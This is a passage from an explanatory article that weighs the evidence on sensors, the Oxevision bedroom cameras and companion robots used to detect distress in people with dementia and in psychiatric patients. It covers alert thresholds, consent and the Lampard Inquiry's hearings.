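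Farina, Brewster and colleagues (2025) report the closest recent test of a live response in *Real‐time detection of agitation in people with dementia*. They installed RadioMe, a system that pairs agitation detection with calming music blended into a live radio programme, in the homes of 20 people for up to four months. Participants were generally satisfied, but the wearables often had connection problems. The team found no sign that the system worsened quality of life or agitation, but this doesn't show that the music helped. There doesn't appear to be a published trial from 2025 or 2026 that sent live agitation alerts to care-home staff and measured whether residents were better off.

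### When staff run out of time

Such a trial would need to measure alarm fatigue. The Toronto researchers sent no alerts, and the Ontario Shores paper doesn't report how many alerts staff received or answered.

Suppose 20 of a home's 100 residents will need someone during a shift, and staff have time to answer 25 alerts on top of their planned work. Staff can't tell whether an alert is correct until they reach the resident, so they answer alerts in no particular order. The table uses the bell-curve example with an AUC of 0.779.

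| Threshold | Distressed residents flagged | False alarms | Total alerts | Distressed residents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 11 | 21 | 10 |
| Medium | 16 | 32 | 48 | 8 |
| Low | 19 | 57 | 76 | 6 |

The low threshold detects nearly everyone in distress, but staff reach fewer of them. Once alerts exceed the time available, the number of distressed residents reached is:

alerts that staff can answer × share of alerts that are correct

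Lowering the threshold reduces the share of alerts that are correct, while the number staff can answer stays the same. The best threshold in this example is roughly the one that produces only as many alerts as staff have time to answer. It should therefore be higher at night, when fewer staff are on duty, even though residents' needs haven't changed.

Staff could do better by going first to the residents with the highest scores. This works better when several alerts are waiting than when they arrive one at a time. However, the table leaves out alarm fatigue, so staff may answer fewer than 25 alerts even when they have time for more.

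Checking each alert with PainChek would add to staff workload. An assessment typically takes about three minutes, according to *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* (Félix, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, 48 alerts would require nearly two and a half hours of assessments. In the paper's test, newly trained Portuguese care workers typically took more than five minutes. Only 42% managed to start an assessment, interrupt it and save it for later, which staff on a busy shift would often need to do.

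Small design choices can also create needless alerts. For *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'*, Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues (2019) studied three English dementia homes through 175 hours of observation and 36 interviews with staff, relatives and residents. One home had fitted location sensors in only part of the building because covering the rest was too expensive, and the system raised repeated false alerts whenever residents walked out of range. Another home had bed sensors with a delay that staff could adjust to each resident's mobility. A delay can prevent needless calls, but it also means that a resident who falls waits longer for help.

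### When alerts become staff records

All three homes kept a computer log of alerts and response times. When someone accused one home of leaving an alert unanswered for 20 minutes, the deputy manager could use the log to show that staff had responded within four minutes. Logs can protect care workers from false accusations and reassure families who live far away.

But the log records when someone turned off the alert, which may not be when the resident got help. One care worker told Hall and colleagues about a previous job where managers set targets for response times. If an alert went off while staff were caring for someone, they would leave that resident, switch off the alert in the other room and then come back. The home's response times would have looked excellent, even though one resident's care had been interrupted and the other was still waiting. In such a home, extra false alarms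 do more harm than the table suggests, because each one can interrupt another resident's care.

Managers can also use sensors to watch staff directly. At one of the homes, managers suspected night workers of sleeping on duty and fitted monitors to bedroom doors without telling them. One worker eventually accepted the monitors but felt managers should have told her beforehand. At another home, some night staff believed managers were using the location system to spy on them, which senior staff denied. The system's training manual included a warning that using it to discipline workers would undermine its value.

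The people Hall and colleagues interviewed showed little recognition that this monitoring might harm staff. It can also harm residents, because a worker who expects managers to check the log has a reason to visit the room with the alarm before the room where someone is crying quietly. The interviews date from 2014 and cover only three homes, so they can't show how common this is, but newer sensors that log more events would give managers more entries to check.

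### What staff do when they arrive

The threshold should depend on how staff will respond. If they sit with the woman for five minutes, a false alarm takes some of their time, and she may enjoy the company. But a false alarm that leads them to give her a sedative could leave her drowsy and unsteady, with her real problem untreated.

LookOut's formula gives different thresholds for visits and sedatives. If a needed visit does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, staff should visit when the probability that a resident needs help is above 10%. If a needless sedative does twice as much harm as a needed one does good, they should give it only when that probability is above 67%. A sensor may therefore be accurate enough to justify a visit but not nearly accurate enough to justify a sedative.

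Staff can answer an alert by starting with the gentlest response and requiring more evidence before each stronger one. *Responsive Behaviors and Pain Management in Hospital Dementia Care* tested a similar stepwise method. Painkiller use didn't rise, perhaps because more than 80% of patients were already taking painkillers, but staff more often helped patients move or change position and offered them food or drink. Offering a snack that a patient doesn't need does very little harm, and the same is usually true of dimming a bright light or closing a noisy door.

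Painkillers fall in between. Félix and colleagues cite an Australian study that identified pain in 66% of people referred for behavioural symptoms of dementia, which is a good reason to check for it early. But the link is disputed. *Pain treatment for nursing home residents differs according to cognitive state*, a study of Austrian homes, cites a meta-analysis that didn't find a strong link between pain and such behaviour.

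The Austrian study also shows why alerts might lead to sedation. About 52% of cognitively impaired residents who couldn't communicate verbally were prescribed antipsychotics, compared with 37% of residents with little or no impairment. Residents with advanced cognitive decline were also more likely to be in pain without a painkiller prescription. The researchers suspect that doctors were treating behaviour caused by pain with antipsychotics, which raise the risk of death in people with dementia. They surveyed residents only once, so they couldn't establish what prompted each prescription. But if doctors in a home already treat pain-related behaviour with antipsychotics, a sensor that detects more agitation could lead them to prescribe more.

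Dovehaven, a British care provider, has a rule that addresses this risk. According to PainChek, staff there must complete a pain assessment before giving anyone an as-needed benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. The company reports that benzodiazepine use fell by 58%, but there was no comparison group, and the rule itself may have discouraged staff from using sedatives. It is still a good rule because it adds a few minutes' delay before a risky treatment. However, if the woman is in pain but gets a falsely low score of five, staff may feel they have ruled pain out and can now sedate her.

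An agitation sensor wouldn't reveal that mistake. Khan and colleagues hope sensors will help staff judge whether a treatment has worked, but a sedated woman moves less, so her wristband could record a calm shift even if she were still in pain.

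## Oxevision: cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

Oxevision is a wall-mounted camera system that measures patients' pulse and breathing in their bedrooms and alerts ward staff to certain kinds of activity. About half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have used it, including on dementia wards. It detects signs of physical risk and doesn't estimate how patients feel. But most of the people it monitors are in serious distress, and some patients and families say the camera made that distress worse. Oxevision has sent alerts to nurses for years, which the Toronto researchers never did, and a public inquiry has questioned staff about what happened after those alerts.

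### What the camera detects

*Economic evaluation of a vision-based patient monitoring and management system* (Malcolm et al., 2022) describes how Oxevision works. An infrared-sensitive camera sits in a secure housing on the bedroom wall, and staff see its readings on tablets and on a monitor in the nurses' station. The software alerts staff if a patient spends a long time in the bathroom or by the door, which may indicate self-harm, or gets out of bed, which may lead to a fall. Wards switch on the alerts that match their main risks, and the acute adult wards in the study left the bed alert off. The bathroom alert works on a time limit, as QuietCare's did, so a patient with an upset stomach could set it off.

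There is fairly good evidence that the cameras can measure pulse and breathing, within limits. Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, statisticians at Oxford, reviewed 45 papers for the Lampard Inquiry (2026), which is investigating more than 2,000 deaths of people under mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. They told a hearing on 23 July that the camera's readings can be comparable to those taken by staff if the patient keeps still and enough skin is visible. Tattoos can interfere with the readings, and the tests covered a limited range of skin tones. A normal reading is good evidence that a patient is breathing, but staff can't tell much from it about whether she is all right.

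Accounts differ on when the camera records and what staff can see. Malcolm and colleagues write that staff can view video only while measuring vital signs or for up to 15 seconds after an alert, when the image is blurred. Williamson (2026) writes in *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial 'Spy Camera' Tech* that the camera records around the clock and staff can open clear live video at any time. NSUN, a user-led mental health network, reports that the company, formerly Oxehealth and now LIO, first conceded in October 2025 that the system records. Malcolm and colleagues claimed only that no video is continuously displayed, which could be true even if the camera never stops recording, but this distinction is unlikely to reassure a patient who fears being filmed.

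### Fewer falls and less self-harm

Patients on these wards have little privacy even without a camera. Staff often have to check on them every 15 minutes, even at night, which could mean 32 interruptions in eight hours. If a nurse can confirm from a tablet that someone is breathing, the patient may sleep better. Malcolm and colleagues cite research in which patients said they slept better, felt safer and had a greater sense of privacy. They also cite positive staff surveys and interviews from 22 wards.

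Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, told the inquiry that the system had supported staff in 1,774 incidents where patients could have come to serious harm, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. That figure doesn't show how often staff would have reached the patient in time without the system.

The published evaluations usually compare the same wards before and after installation. Ndebele and colleagues (2022) studied a men's psychiatric intensive care ward with 12 camera-equipped bedrooms, using data on 31 patients over two years. Assaults fell overall, as did the use of fast-acting sedation after assaults, but the fall in bedroom assaults wasn't statistically significant. Two of the authors worked for Oxehealth.

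Wright and Singh studied two dementia wards in the same trust, with cameras in half of the 24 bedrooms. Night-time bedroom falls dropped by 48%, from 1.14 per patient to 0.59, according to the figures Malcolm and colleagues used. This is probably the most promising result for older people, because it is easy to see how an alert that a patient has got up could bring a nurse in time to prevent a fall. But the researchers had no control ward, and they compared a 12-month period with a 22-month one.

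Ndebele and colleagues (2024) did use control wards, and reported that bedroom self-harm fell by 44% on two acute wards with Oxevision, relative to wards without it. On the Oxevision wards alone, it fell by 22%, but this was not statistically significant, so the data were also compatible with an increase. Oxehealth employees were again involved in the study.

The two percentages differ because self-harm rose on the control wards. For both to be right, it must have risen by about 39%, since a 22% fall compared with a 39% rise is a relative reduction of 44% (0.78 / 1.39 = 0.56). Chua and colleagues objected that this comparison exaggerates the benefit, and Donnelly and Christodoulou agreed that the criticism was fair. Control wards normally strengthen a study by indicating what would have happened without the cameras. But nobody has explained the rise, and with so few wards, a couple of very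 unwell new patients could push up the control figure.

Another problem is that the study counted self-harm in bedrooms. If patients harmed themselves elsewhere to avoid the camera, the bedroom figure would fall without anyone being safer. CQC's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), a review the regulator commissioned from the consultancy SQW, includes patients' examples suggesting that the technology could increase or change the risk of self-harm.

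### The disputed meta-analysis

Kekic and colleagues tried to overcome the small samples by pooling incident reports from six trusts. A journal published their first version in 2023 but retracted it. Some of the authors worked for Oxehealth and had listed the company as their affiliation, but hadn't declared it in the conflict-of-interest section. The journal hid authors' names and affiliations from its reviewers, so they didn't know about the connection. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors.

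An extended version published in 2026 covers self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and fast-acting sedation. It reports a "promising association" between the system and fewer safety incidents, and calls for studies with stronger controls. Stop Oxevision, a campaign led by people with experience of psychiatric care, lists a reply disputing this in *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). According to the reply's title, the analysis shows no statistically significant association with four of the five safety measures.

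The retraction concerned disclosure, so it doesn't show that the numbers were wrong. The statistical method is a bigger concern because it assumes that Oxevision has the same true effect in every trust and that results differ only by chance. Donnelly and Christodoulou said there was no formal test of whether the results were similar enough to combine. If the effect varies between trusts, a method that allows for this will usually give wider confidence intervals, which can make a significant result non-significant. With so few trusts, however, a non-significant result wouldn't show that the cameras have no effect.

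In 2024, Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of surveillance technology on psychiatric wards and judged the results too different to pool. They found insufficient evidence that the technology made wards safer or cheaper. Nine of the studies declared a conflict of interest. The CQC review, based on 68 documents and 11 interviews, also found that much of the evidence came from people with a stake in the argument, including campaigners against the technology.

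Donnelly and Christodoulou concluded that there is "only limited and cautious support" for using Oxevision on mental health wards. None of the papers they reviewed was a randomised trial of the system in that setting. Fiona Scolding, LIO's barrister, pointed out that companies often fund clinical research and that psychiatric studies tend to be small. She suggested that withholding a treatment known to be useful would be unethical. Donnelly agreed that this would matter if there were compelling evidence of benefit, but the benefit is still uncertain. Researchers could also randomise the order in which wards get the cameras, so that every ward would eventually have them.

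### Savings from fewer hours with patients

The financial case depends mainly on one-to-one observation, in which a staff member stays with a high-risk patient. Malcolm and colleagues estimated that Oxevision saves £272 per patient on acute adult wards, assuming that it cuts one-to-one observation hours by 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in hours ran from a 36% cut to a 13% increase. Without the assumed cut, the system did not save money. Covering its cost in cash would have required a 33% cut, because part of the estimated saving was staff time freed for other work.

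On dementia wards the estimate was much higher, at £4,591 per patient, and assumed a 71% cut in one-to-one hours. That cut was statistically significant, but it came from the study by Wright and Singh, who noted a policy change during data collection. The new policy may explain much of the reduction. Even so, a cut of only 2% would have been enough to break even once freed staff time was counted.

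A companion analysis of psychiatric intensive care put the annual saving at about £72,000 per ward. Leaving out the uncertain cut in one-to-one hours reduced it to £1,140. Oxehealth funded both analyses. In another economic paper, Buckley and colleagues acknowledged that Oxevision's maker had taken part in the decision to publish. The journal retracted the paper on 15 July 2026 because of problems with its data, assumptions and handling of possible bias. Williamson reports that one trust spent more than £2.4 million on the system despite a critical internal report.

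These savings also conflict with national guidance. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, published in February 2025, state that hospitals shouldn't use technology introduced specifically to reduce the time staff spend with patients. A hospital could follow the principles by having staff spend the freed hours talking with patients or doing activities with them. This would save less money but might benefit patients more.

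### When being watched causes distress

Sophie Alderman was 27 when she killed herself in an Essex hospital in August 2022. Her mother, Tammy Smith, says Sophie's illness contributed to a fear of being spied on and a deep discomfort around cameras. Smith has told the inquiry that Oxevision contributed to Sophie's paranoia. She also says there was no clear record that Sophie understood the system or agreed to it.

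For someone with this fear, a camera on the bedroom wall makes a delusion harder to dispute, because a nurse can't truthfully tell her that nobody is filming her. The CQC review warns that cameras could worsen symptoms and lead to longer-term trauma, and that failing to obtain consent can cause significant distress. Hat Porter of Stop Oxevision gave evidence about the effects on patients' health and recovery, in a recorded session introduced in the Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025).

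Other patients find the system reassuring. NSUN argues that they are often reassured because they misunderstand what the system can do. A patient might sleep well because she believes a nurse is watching the screen all night, when in fact nobody looks unless an alert goes off. Better sleep is still a benefit, but she may not call for help if she is counting on someone to notice that she is in trouble.

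Nobody knows how common either reaction is. Few of the studies that Donnelly and Christodoulou reviewed included interviews with patients, and people with strong views are more likely to volunteer for an interview or join a campaign. The testimony shows that some patients have found the cameras frightening, but staff considering the system for their ward can't tell from it whether to expect that reaction in one patient in 50 or one in three.

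Newer systems use radar and show staff a stick figure or a dot, according to CQC's August 2025 *Brief guide* for its inspectors. That should help patients who mainly object to staff seeing them undressed, but it may do little for someone who is afraid of being watched at all.

### Alerts that nobody answered

Smith also says that Oxevision raised an alert before her daughter's death and nobody answered it. In another Essex case, the family's lawyer, Nina Ali, says that staff muted alerts and left Elise Sebastian alone for nearly 30 minutes before finding her unresponsive. Williamson reports that the system has been linked to at least four inpatient deaths. These accounts are strong evidence that detecting danger doesn't protect a patient unless staff respond, although they don't establish what would have happened without the cameras, and the inquiry hasn't yet made findings about them.

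Staff evidence to the inquiry helps explain why they might not come. Dawn Low, who had worked several shifts before she learned what Oxevision was, said that "the noise was constant" and that colleagues seemed to ignore it. This sounds like alarm fatigue. Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant, said her only training was a colleague showing her how the system worked. She used it for observations she was supposed to carry out on patients, including one about whom the inquiry later heard evidence.

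LIO presents Oxevision as an addition to ordinary care, and Chloe Cawston, another staff witness, agreed that it shouldn't replace in-person checks. But staff also described shortages and, at times, more observations than anyone could complete. On such a shift, a worker with a tablet has an obvious reason to check the screen instead of visiting the patient, who then loses a conversation as well as a safety check. Smith told the inquiry that patients need someone to ask, "Are you OK?", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*.

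Jill Archibald, a consultant nurse who gave expert evidence, said that in her experience the system works only if someone is assigned to carry the device and respond to its alerts, so it added work instead of saving time. It did show staff what was happening in bedrooms when they weren't there. In the Essex cases she reviewed, she couldn't see a direct link between the technology and better care.

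### The harm that a threshold leaves out

LookOut's formula leaves out the harm of being watched by a bedroom camera. This harm is the same whether or not the system alerts anyone, so it cancels out when a designer compares acting with doing nothing. The best threshold therefore doesn't change, even if the patient hates the camera.

A hospital could therefore set every alert perfectly and still do more harm than good by having the system on. Switching it on is a separate decision, justified only if the harm the alerts prevent is greater than w.

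Suppose a patient needs help on five nights in 100. Staff making ordinary checks miss two of those nights, but only one with the camera. If a missed night has a penalty of 10, as in the earlier example of the woman in the hall, the camera prevents 10 points of harm over 100 nights, or 0.1 a night. Hearing a question through the loudspeaker had a penalty of 0.5. The camera therefore does more harm than good if being filmed for a night bothers the patient more than a fifth as much as hearing that question, even before counting false alarms.

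Fear of the camera can also mean that she needs help on more nights. The table adds this possibility, using invented figures. They assume that the system detects 80% of bad nights and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and that staff answer every alert.

| In 100 nights | No camera | Camera she doesn't mind | Camera that frightens her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nights she needs help | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Nights she needs help and gets none | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
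| Share of alerts that are correct | – | 30% | 38% |

The frightening camera gives the patient two extra bad nights in every 100, but it does well by the usual measures. Staff miss fewer bad nights than they would without it. A higher share of its alerts are also correct than if she didn't mind the camera, because it causes some of the distress that sets them off.

Comparing alerts with nurses' notes would not reveal this. The better evaluations count all self-harm on wards with and without cameras, which would pick up some of it. But their figures wouldn't include a woman who lies awake frightened and harms nobody. Researchers would have to ask patients on both kinds of ward how distressed they were and keep those answers separate from the alerts.

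The cameras also probably harm some patients more than others. NHS England asks hospitals to look separately at outcomes for patients with paranoia or past trauma, because monitoring may affect them more. Some of these patients are also at high risk of harming themselves. A rule that puts cameras in the rooms of patients at highest risk of self-harm could therefore select many of the patients cameras harm most.

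### From opting out to opting in

The patient usually knows better than anyone else how much the camera bothers her, so asking for her consent also provides information needed for the calculation. For years, hospitals often didn't ask. Malcolm and colleagues wrote that staff told patients about the system and that patients could ask to have it turned off. Porter told the inquiry that hospitals relied on posters and implied consent, and used vague terms such as "optical sensor" for a camera.

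An opt-out counts silence as agreement, which is a poor assumption on a psychiatric ward. A new patient may stay silent because they are sedated, confused, withdrawn or afraid of seeming difficult.

NHS England's principles require staff to seek consent from every patient who has the capacity to give it, and rule out blanket use across a ward. If a patient lacks capacity, staff should ask someone with legal authority to decide for her, such as the holder of a lasting power of attorney. If nobody has that authority, they must follow a formal process to decide what is in her best interests. They should reassess her capacity when her condition changes and, if she regains it, ask her directly.

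Under the CQC's guide for inspectors, hospitals need consent or a best-interests assessment only for patients who are not detained under the Mental Health Act. For detained patients, hospitals should follow the Act's code of practice and consider the patients' views. A detained patient who has capacity and says no would have a stronger objection under NHS England's principles than under the CQC's guide.

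In March 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the NHS, found failings in how the Essex trust used Oxevision with a patient known as Miss B. According to Stop Oxevision, the ombudsman ordered the trust to pay her compensation and change its latest policy. A rapid review then gave the trust the option of pausing the system or keeping it with immediate controls. The trust kept it, but now leaves it off unless a patient gives informed consent. A 2025 review of the trust's consent procedures had offered only "limited assurance".

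Switching the default changes who bears the risk of a mistake. Under an opt-out, a patient who can't bring herself to object may spend weeks under a camera that frightens her, while a patient who would have welcomed the camera may go without it under an opt-in because nobody explained it properly. Going without the camera seems less serious while the evidence of benefit is weak and staff still have to make their usual checks. It would seem more serious if a good trial found that the cameras halved falls on dementia wards, where many patients can't give informed consent.

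### The Lampard Inquiry's evidence

In July 2026, the Lampard Inquiry compared Essex with two other trusts that had tried Oxevision. Leicestershire Partnership Trust piloted it and decided against it because evidence was lacking and its existing equipment did some of the same things. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, in northern England, uses it for vital signs and alerts at night. Patients there can opt out, but a team of professionals can overrule them. The trust's own reports from 2024 showed that staff were also using the system during the day, outside its official limits. The trust is now reviewing the system and may stop using it.

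Archibald recommended that Oxevision be used only with a clinical reason and the patient's consent. She also called for face-to-face training, logs of who views the system, audits that include the experience of patients and families, and national standards on how staff must respond to alerts. Such standards would help with unanswered alerts if wards have enough staff to meet them, but they wouldn't help a patient whose main problem is the camera.

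A lawyer for bereaved families asked the statisticians whether the benefits outweigh the disadvantages. Donnelly replied that this wasn't a statistical question, because privacy, dignity and safety are measured on different scales. She said no study could supply a number above which monitoring becomes acceptable, and "that's where human judgement will come in". Better data would still narrow the disagreement, because people who value privacy differently could at least know how many falls monitoring prevents.

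Further hearings began in Chelmsford on 5 October. Baroness Kate Lampard, who chairs the inquiry, had said she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". She added that the evidence on monitoring technology would be relevant across the country. NSUN's *the Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* describes the October hearings as the last on the subject before she considers making interim recommendations, and calls for every NHS service to stop using Oxevision.

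The October evidence also covered national bodies' actions. According to Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), NHS England referred ten trusts to the CQC after the campaign reviewed trusts' use of the system. Stop Oxevision argues that regulators spent years passing responsibility to one another. Its lawyers have also asked the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, to investigate whether the system handles patients' data lawfully.

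Lampard doesn't appear to have made an interim recommendation on Oxevision by early December 2026. On 21 October, after the hearings, lawyers for Stop Oxevision, bereaved families and the charity INQUEST were still asking her to recommend its removal in Essex and nationally.

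## Robots for people with dementia: when to ask and when to hold back

An Oxevision alert goes to ward staff, and the patient may never learn of it. A robot at home can speak to the person before it contacts anyone else. If she can answer, the robot may find out what is wrong without waking the family. But someone with dementia may not understand the question, and a badly chosen question can upset her.

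### Why carers often let a mistake stand

In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) asked 14 people how a home robot should respond to disorientation, which means losing track of the time, the place or who people are. The participants were four family carers, three professional carers and seven practitioners, including nurses and an occupational therapist. The researchers acknowledge that they interviewed nobody with dementia, so the study shows what carers and practitioners believe upsets people with dementia.

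The carers recognised disorientation from behaviour, such as asking the same question repeatedly, waiting for a meal at the wrong time or being up at night. They often chose not to correct a disoriented person, such as a woman who thinks it is morning when it's three o'clock at night. One said that trying to reorient residents could overwhelm them and lead to difficult behaviour. Another said residents got angry "because that's not their reality". A family carer had found that telling her relative the time used to help but no longer did.

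These carers had noticed the confusion and decided that correcting it would do more harm than good. Someone counting unanswered signs of confusion would mistake some of this restraint for neglect.

Twelve of the 14 participants were open to a robot that supported people without correcting them. Ten wanted it to bring in a carer in some situations, such as a safety risk. One family carer wanted a phone call, because a call suggests urgency, while a mental health practitioner hoped the robot could get someone back to bed without disturbing the carer. A robot could meet both wishes only if it could tell a harmless night-time walk from a dangerous one.

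Some of the suggestions conflict with the carers' own advice. One was for the robot to say, "it's dark outside, it's night, it's not time to get up yet". This is gentle, but it still contradicts the woman in the hall if she believes she is a nurse on the night shift. A professional carer thought people might take a correction better from a computer, because carers' constant corrections irritate them. This could be true, and researchers could test it by comparing how people react to the same words from a carer and from a device.

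### Who hears first

A system can give the person more control by letting her explain what happened. *Investigating an Intelligent System to Monitor & Explain Abnormal Activity Patterns* (Lee, Siewiorek and Bernardino, 2023) describes a prototype that uses motion sensors to flag events such as unusually frequent trips to the toilet. It notifies a carer, who can ask for more information. The software then waits until the older person is resting or idle, asks her by voice or text, and lets her decide how much to share.

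The carer still hears about the toilet trips before she does, so she can explain them but can't decide whether the carer is told. The system could ask her before sending the alert, but that would take time, and one older participant worried about people who couldn't reply in an emergency.

Asking first would also produce a lot of questions. The prototype treats an activity as abnormal if its length, frequency or starting time falls outside the middle 90% of the expected range. Each measure therefore flags about 10% of ordinary activities. If the three were independent, the prototype would flag about 27% of ordinary activities (1 − 0.9³). The team reports 89% accuracy in detecting abnormal events, but the labels apparently came from the same statistical rule, so this doesn't show that anything was wrong when those events occurred. The data came from one 57-year-old man over 21 days.

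The team showed a video of the prototype to five professional carers and five older adults, who liked being able to control what they shared. None of the older adults lived alone or had cognitive impairment, and the team never installed the system in a home.

Hyodol, a South Korean doll that talks like a grandchild, comes closer to asking the person first. In 2023, Aju Daily reported that dolls with a mobile connection could ask people how they were and notify a carer if the reply was abnormal or nobody answered. Hyodol's maker says about 14,500 are in use, according to Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026).

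The user can also send an alert herself. Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si* explains that holding the doll's hand for more than three seconds sends an emergency message to a guardian or official. The robot doesn't have to infer her feelings, but she has to remember how the alert works. Malay Mail reports that the doll also asks users to hold its hand as a sign of affection, so unless newer versions work differently, a user who does this could call for help by accident.

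### What ElliQ and Hyodol pass on

ElliQ, which the Israeli company Intuition Robotics sells in the United States, is a lamp-like tabletop robot with a screen. It starts conversations unprompted, for example by asking how someone slept. According to ElliQ's help page, it tells the user's main contact about pain or feeling unwell only with the user's explicit consent. Its maker didn't design it for people with severe cognitive impairment. It stays silent at night unless the user calls it, so it would say nothing to the woman in the hall.

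The Robot Report describes a newer ElliQ feature that tracks changes in sleep, mood and daily activity and can alert relatives and clinicians to a "yellow light". The software is then passing on its own inference, not just what the user has said. Someone who is happy for ElliQ to tell her son that her knee hurts may not want it to tell him she seems low.

The Hyodol doll asks about mood, pain, sleep, meals and medication twice a day. Accounts differ on how much of this it passes on. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, write that guardians and local welfare centres receive all the monitoring data. The company's head told AFP that users agree in advance to share certain recordings, including those about mood and pain, with welfare workers. Both accounts could be true if the consent form is broad enough,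 but a user deciding whether to tell the doll she has been crying needs to know who else will find out.

The two devices also respond differently to silence. If a user doesn't answer ElliQ's question, it turns off its microphones after a few seconds. If she didn't answer Hyodol, in the version Aju Daily described, someone could come to check on her. ElliQ's rule is better for a user who doesn't feel like talking and Hyodol's for one who has collapsed, but neither allows for one who needs half a minute to find her words.

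### What the evaluations found

*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. Of the 173 who replied, 80% said they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. Another 105 people didn't reply, but even if none of them felt less lonely, about half of everyone approached did. However, ElliQ presented the survey itself, so some users may have answered politely because they thought of it as a friend. The survey also had no comparison group, and employees of the company that makes ElliQ co-wrote the paper.

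Some users disliked being prompted several times a day. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which older people found companion robots intrusive or patronising. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, interviewed an 88-year-old widower who values ElliQ's company but sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. As dementia progresses, a user may become unable to tell it this.

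Jung, Kim and colleagues followed 278 users of the Hyodol doll for about six months, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. The study had no control group, though, and participants also received home care and video interviews about their mood. The season may have helped too, since the first survey took place in winter and the second between July and November. Symptoms didn't change significantly among the 14 users with clinically diagnosed depression. The doll's maker supported the research.

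Studies of long-term users can also miss people who gave up early. Lee, Yun and Park (2024), in *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, gave Hyodol to 41 people. Six returned it within a week and 11 more after four months, a total of 41%.

There is less evidence for people with dementia. In *A Conversational Robot for Cognitively Impaired Older People Who Live Alone*, Nagata, Satake and colleagues (2025) gave a small talking robot to 11 people, most of whom had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, for 16 weeks. The nine who finished found it easy to use, but the changes in loneliness and depression weren't statistically significant. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. One woman dropped out because the robot kept interrupting video calls with her family, and those calls were probably better for her than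 talking to the robot.

In *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer depression risk from how often users chatted with the Hyodol doll, patted it, did its quizzes and reported eating meals, and from how positive their answers were. Like the Minder team, they used Youden's J to help choose the 40% threshold.

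In a test on 45 new users, the model flagged nine of the ten whose depression needed referral, but also 28 of the 35 others. Only 24% of its flags were correct, compared with 22% if it had flagged everyone. The researchers recognise the problem and suggest that a welfare worker phone each flagged person before making any referral. That is a sensible safeguard, but the welfare centre would have to phone 37 of the 45 people, so it might as well phone them all.

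### How to ask

For someone with dementia, a good question depends as little as possible on memory. Lai, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI*, worked with two people who had cared for relatives with dementia to design follow-up questions for a reminder program. The carers advised asking about things the person can check now:

| Relies on memory | Can be checked now |
|---|---|
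| What did you eat for breakfast? | Is your breakfast plate empty? |
| Did you brush your teeth? | Are your teeth clean? |
| Did you take your medication? | How many pills are left in your morning pillbox? |

The team tested the idea only in simulation, where GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, wrote both the questions and the replies. But earlier research on real conversations supports the advice. For *Do You Remember?*, Small and Perry (2005) recorded 18 people with Alzheimer's disease talking with their spouses. Conversations broke down more often after questions about past events than after questions about general knowledge.

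By the same reasoning, "Does anything hurt now?" should be easier to answer than "Did you have a bad night?" But answers about feelings are harder to verify than answers about meals, which a carer can check by looking at the plate.

Small and Perry also found that yes/no questions worked better than open ones. But someone who has lost track of the conversation may say "yes" to be agreeable. A robot could ask both "Are you comfortable?" and "Does anything hurt?" and treat two yeses as a sign that the person hasn't understood, though this means bothering them twice. It may be kinder to offer a choice, such as "Would you like the light on, or some company?", which lets them say what they want without naming a feeling. An open question such as "How are you?" still makes sense in early dementia, because the person may mention something the designer never thought of.

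She also has to realise that the question is for her. *Remindful* (Lai and Mihailidis, 2026) tested tablet reminders in two homes. In one, a man didn't respond well to spoken reminders until they included his name. His granddaughter wasn't sure whether he had thought the sound came from the television.

In the second home, reminders made a man doubt his own memory by repeatedly asking about tasks he believed he had finished. His wife recalled him saying, "I have no idea what I really do". That doubt is more serious than irritation, and more serious than the harm assumed for a needless question in the earlier calculations.

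Carers in Akinrintoyo and Salomons's interviews described more agitation in the late afternoon and evening, so a robot that asks its daily questions after dinner may be asking at the worst time. Being interrupted on the phone seems to have bothered a woman who dropped out of Nagata and colleagues' study, so the robot should also wait until the person is off the phone.

### What silence and "I'm fine" can mean

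The man in the second *Remindful* home acknowledged only 252 of 979 reminders. Sometimes he was out, the reminder expired before he reached the tablet, or the equipment failed, so the low count isn't necessarily a cause for worry. The man in the first home acknowledged 120 of 144, but he sometimes pressed "Done" without having done the task. His relatives could work out what had happened because they knew the household, but the log alone didn't show it.

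When a robot asks a woman with dementia how she feels, her response can be hard to interpret. If she doesn't reply, she may not know that the robot is addressing her, or she may want some peace. If she says "I'm fine", she may mean it, or she may be saying it out of lifelong polite habit. She may also have forgotten the pain that woke her ten minutes ago, or be unable to find a word for it. Her answer is fairly good evidence that she doesn't want to talk, but weaker evidence that she doesn't need help.

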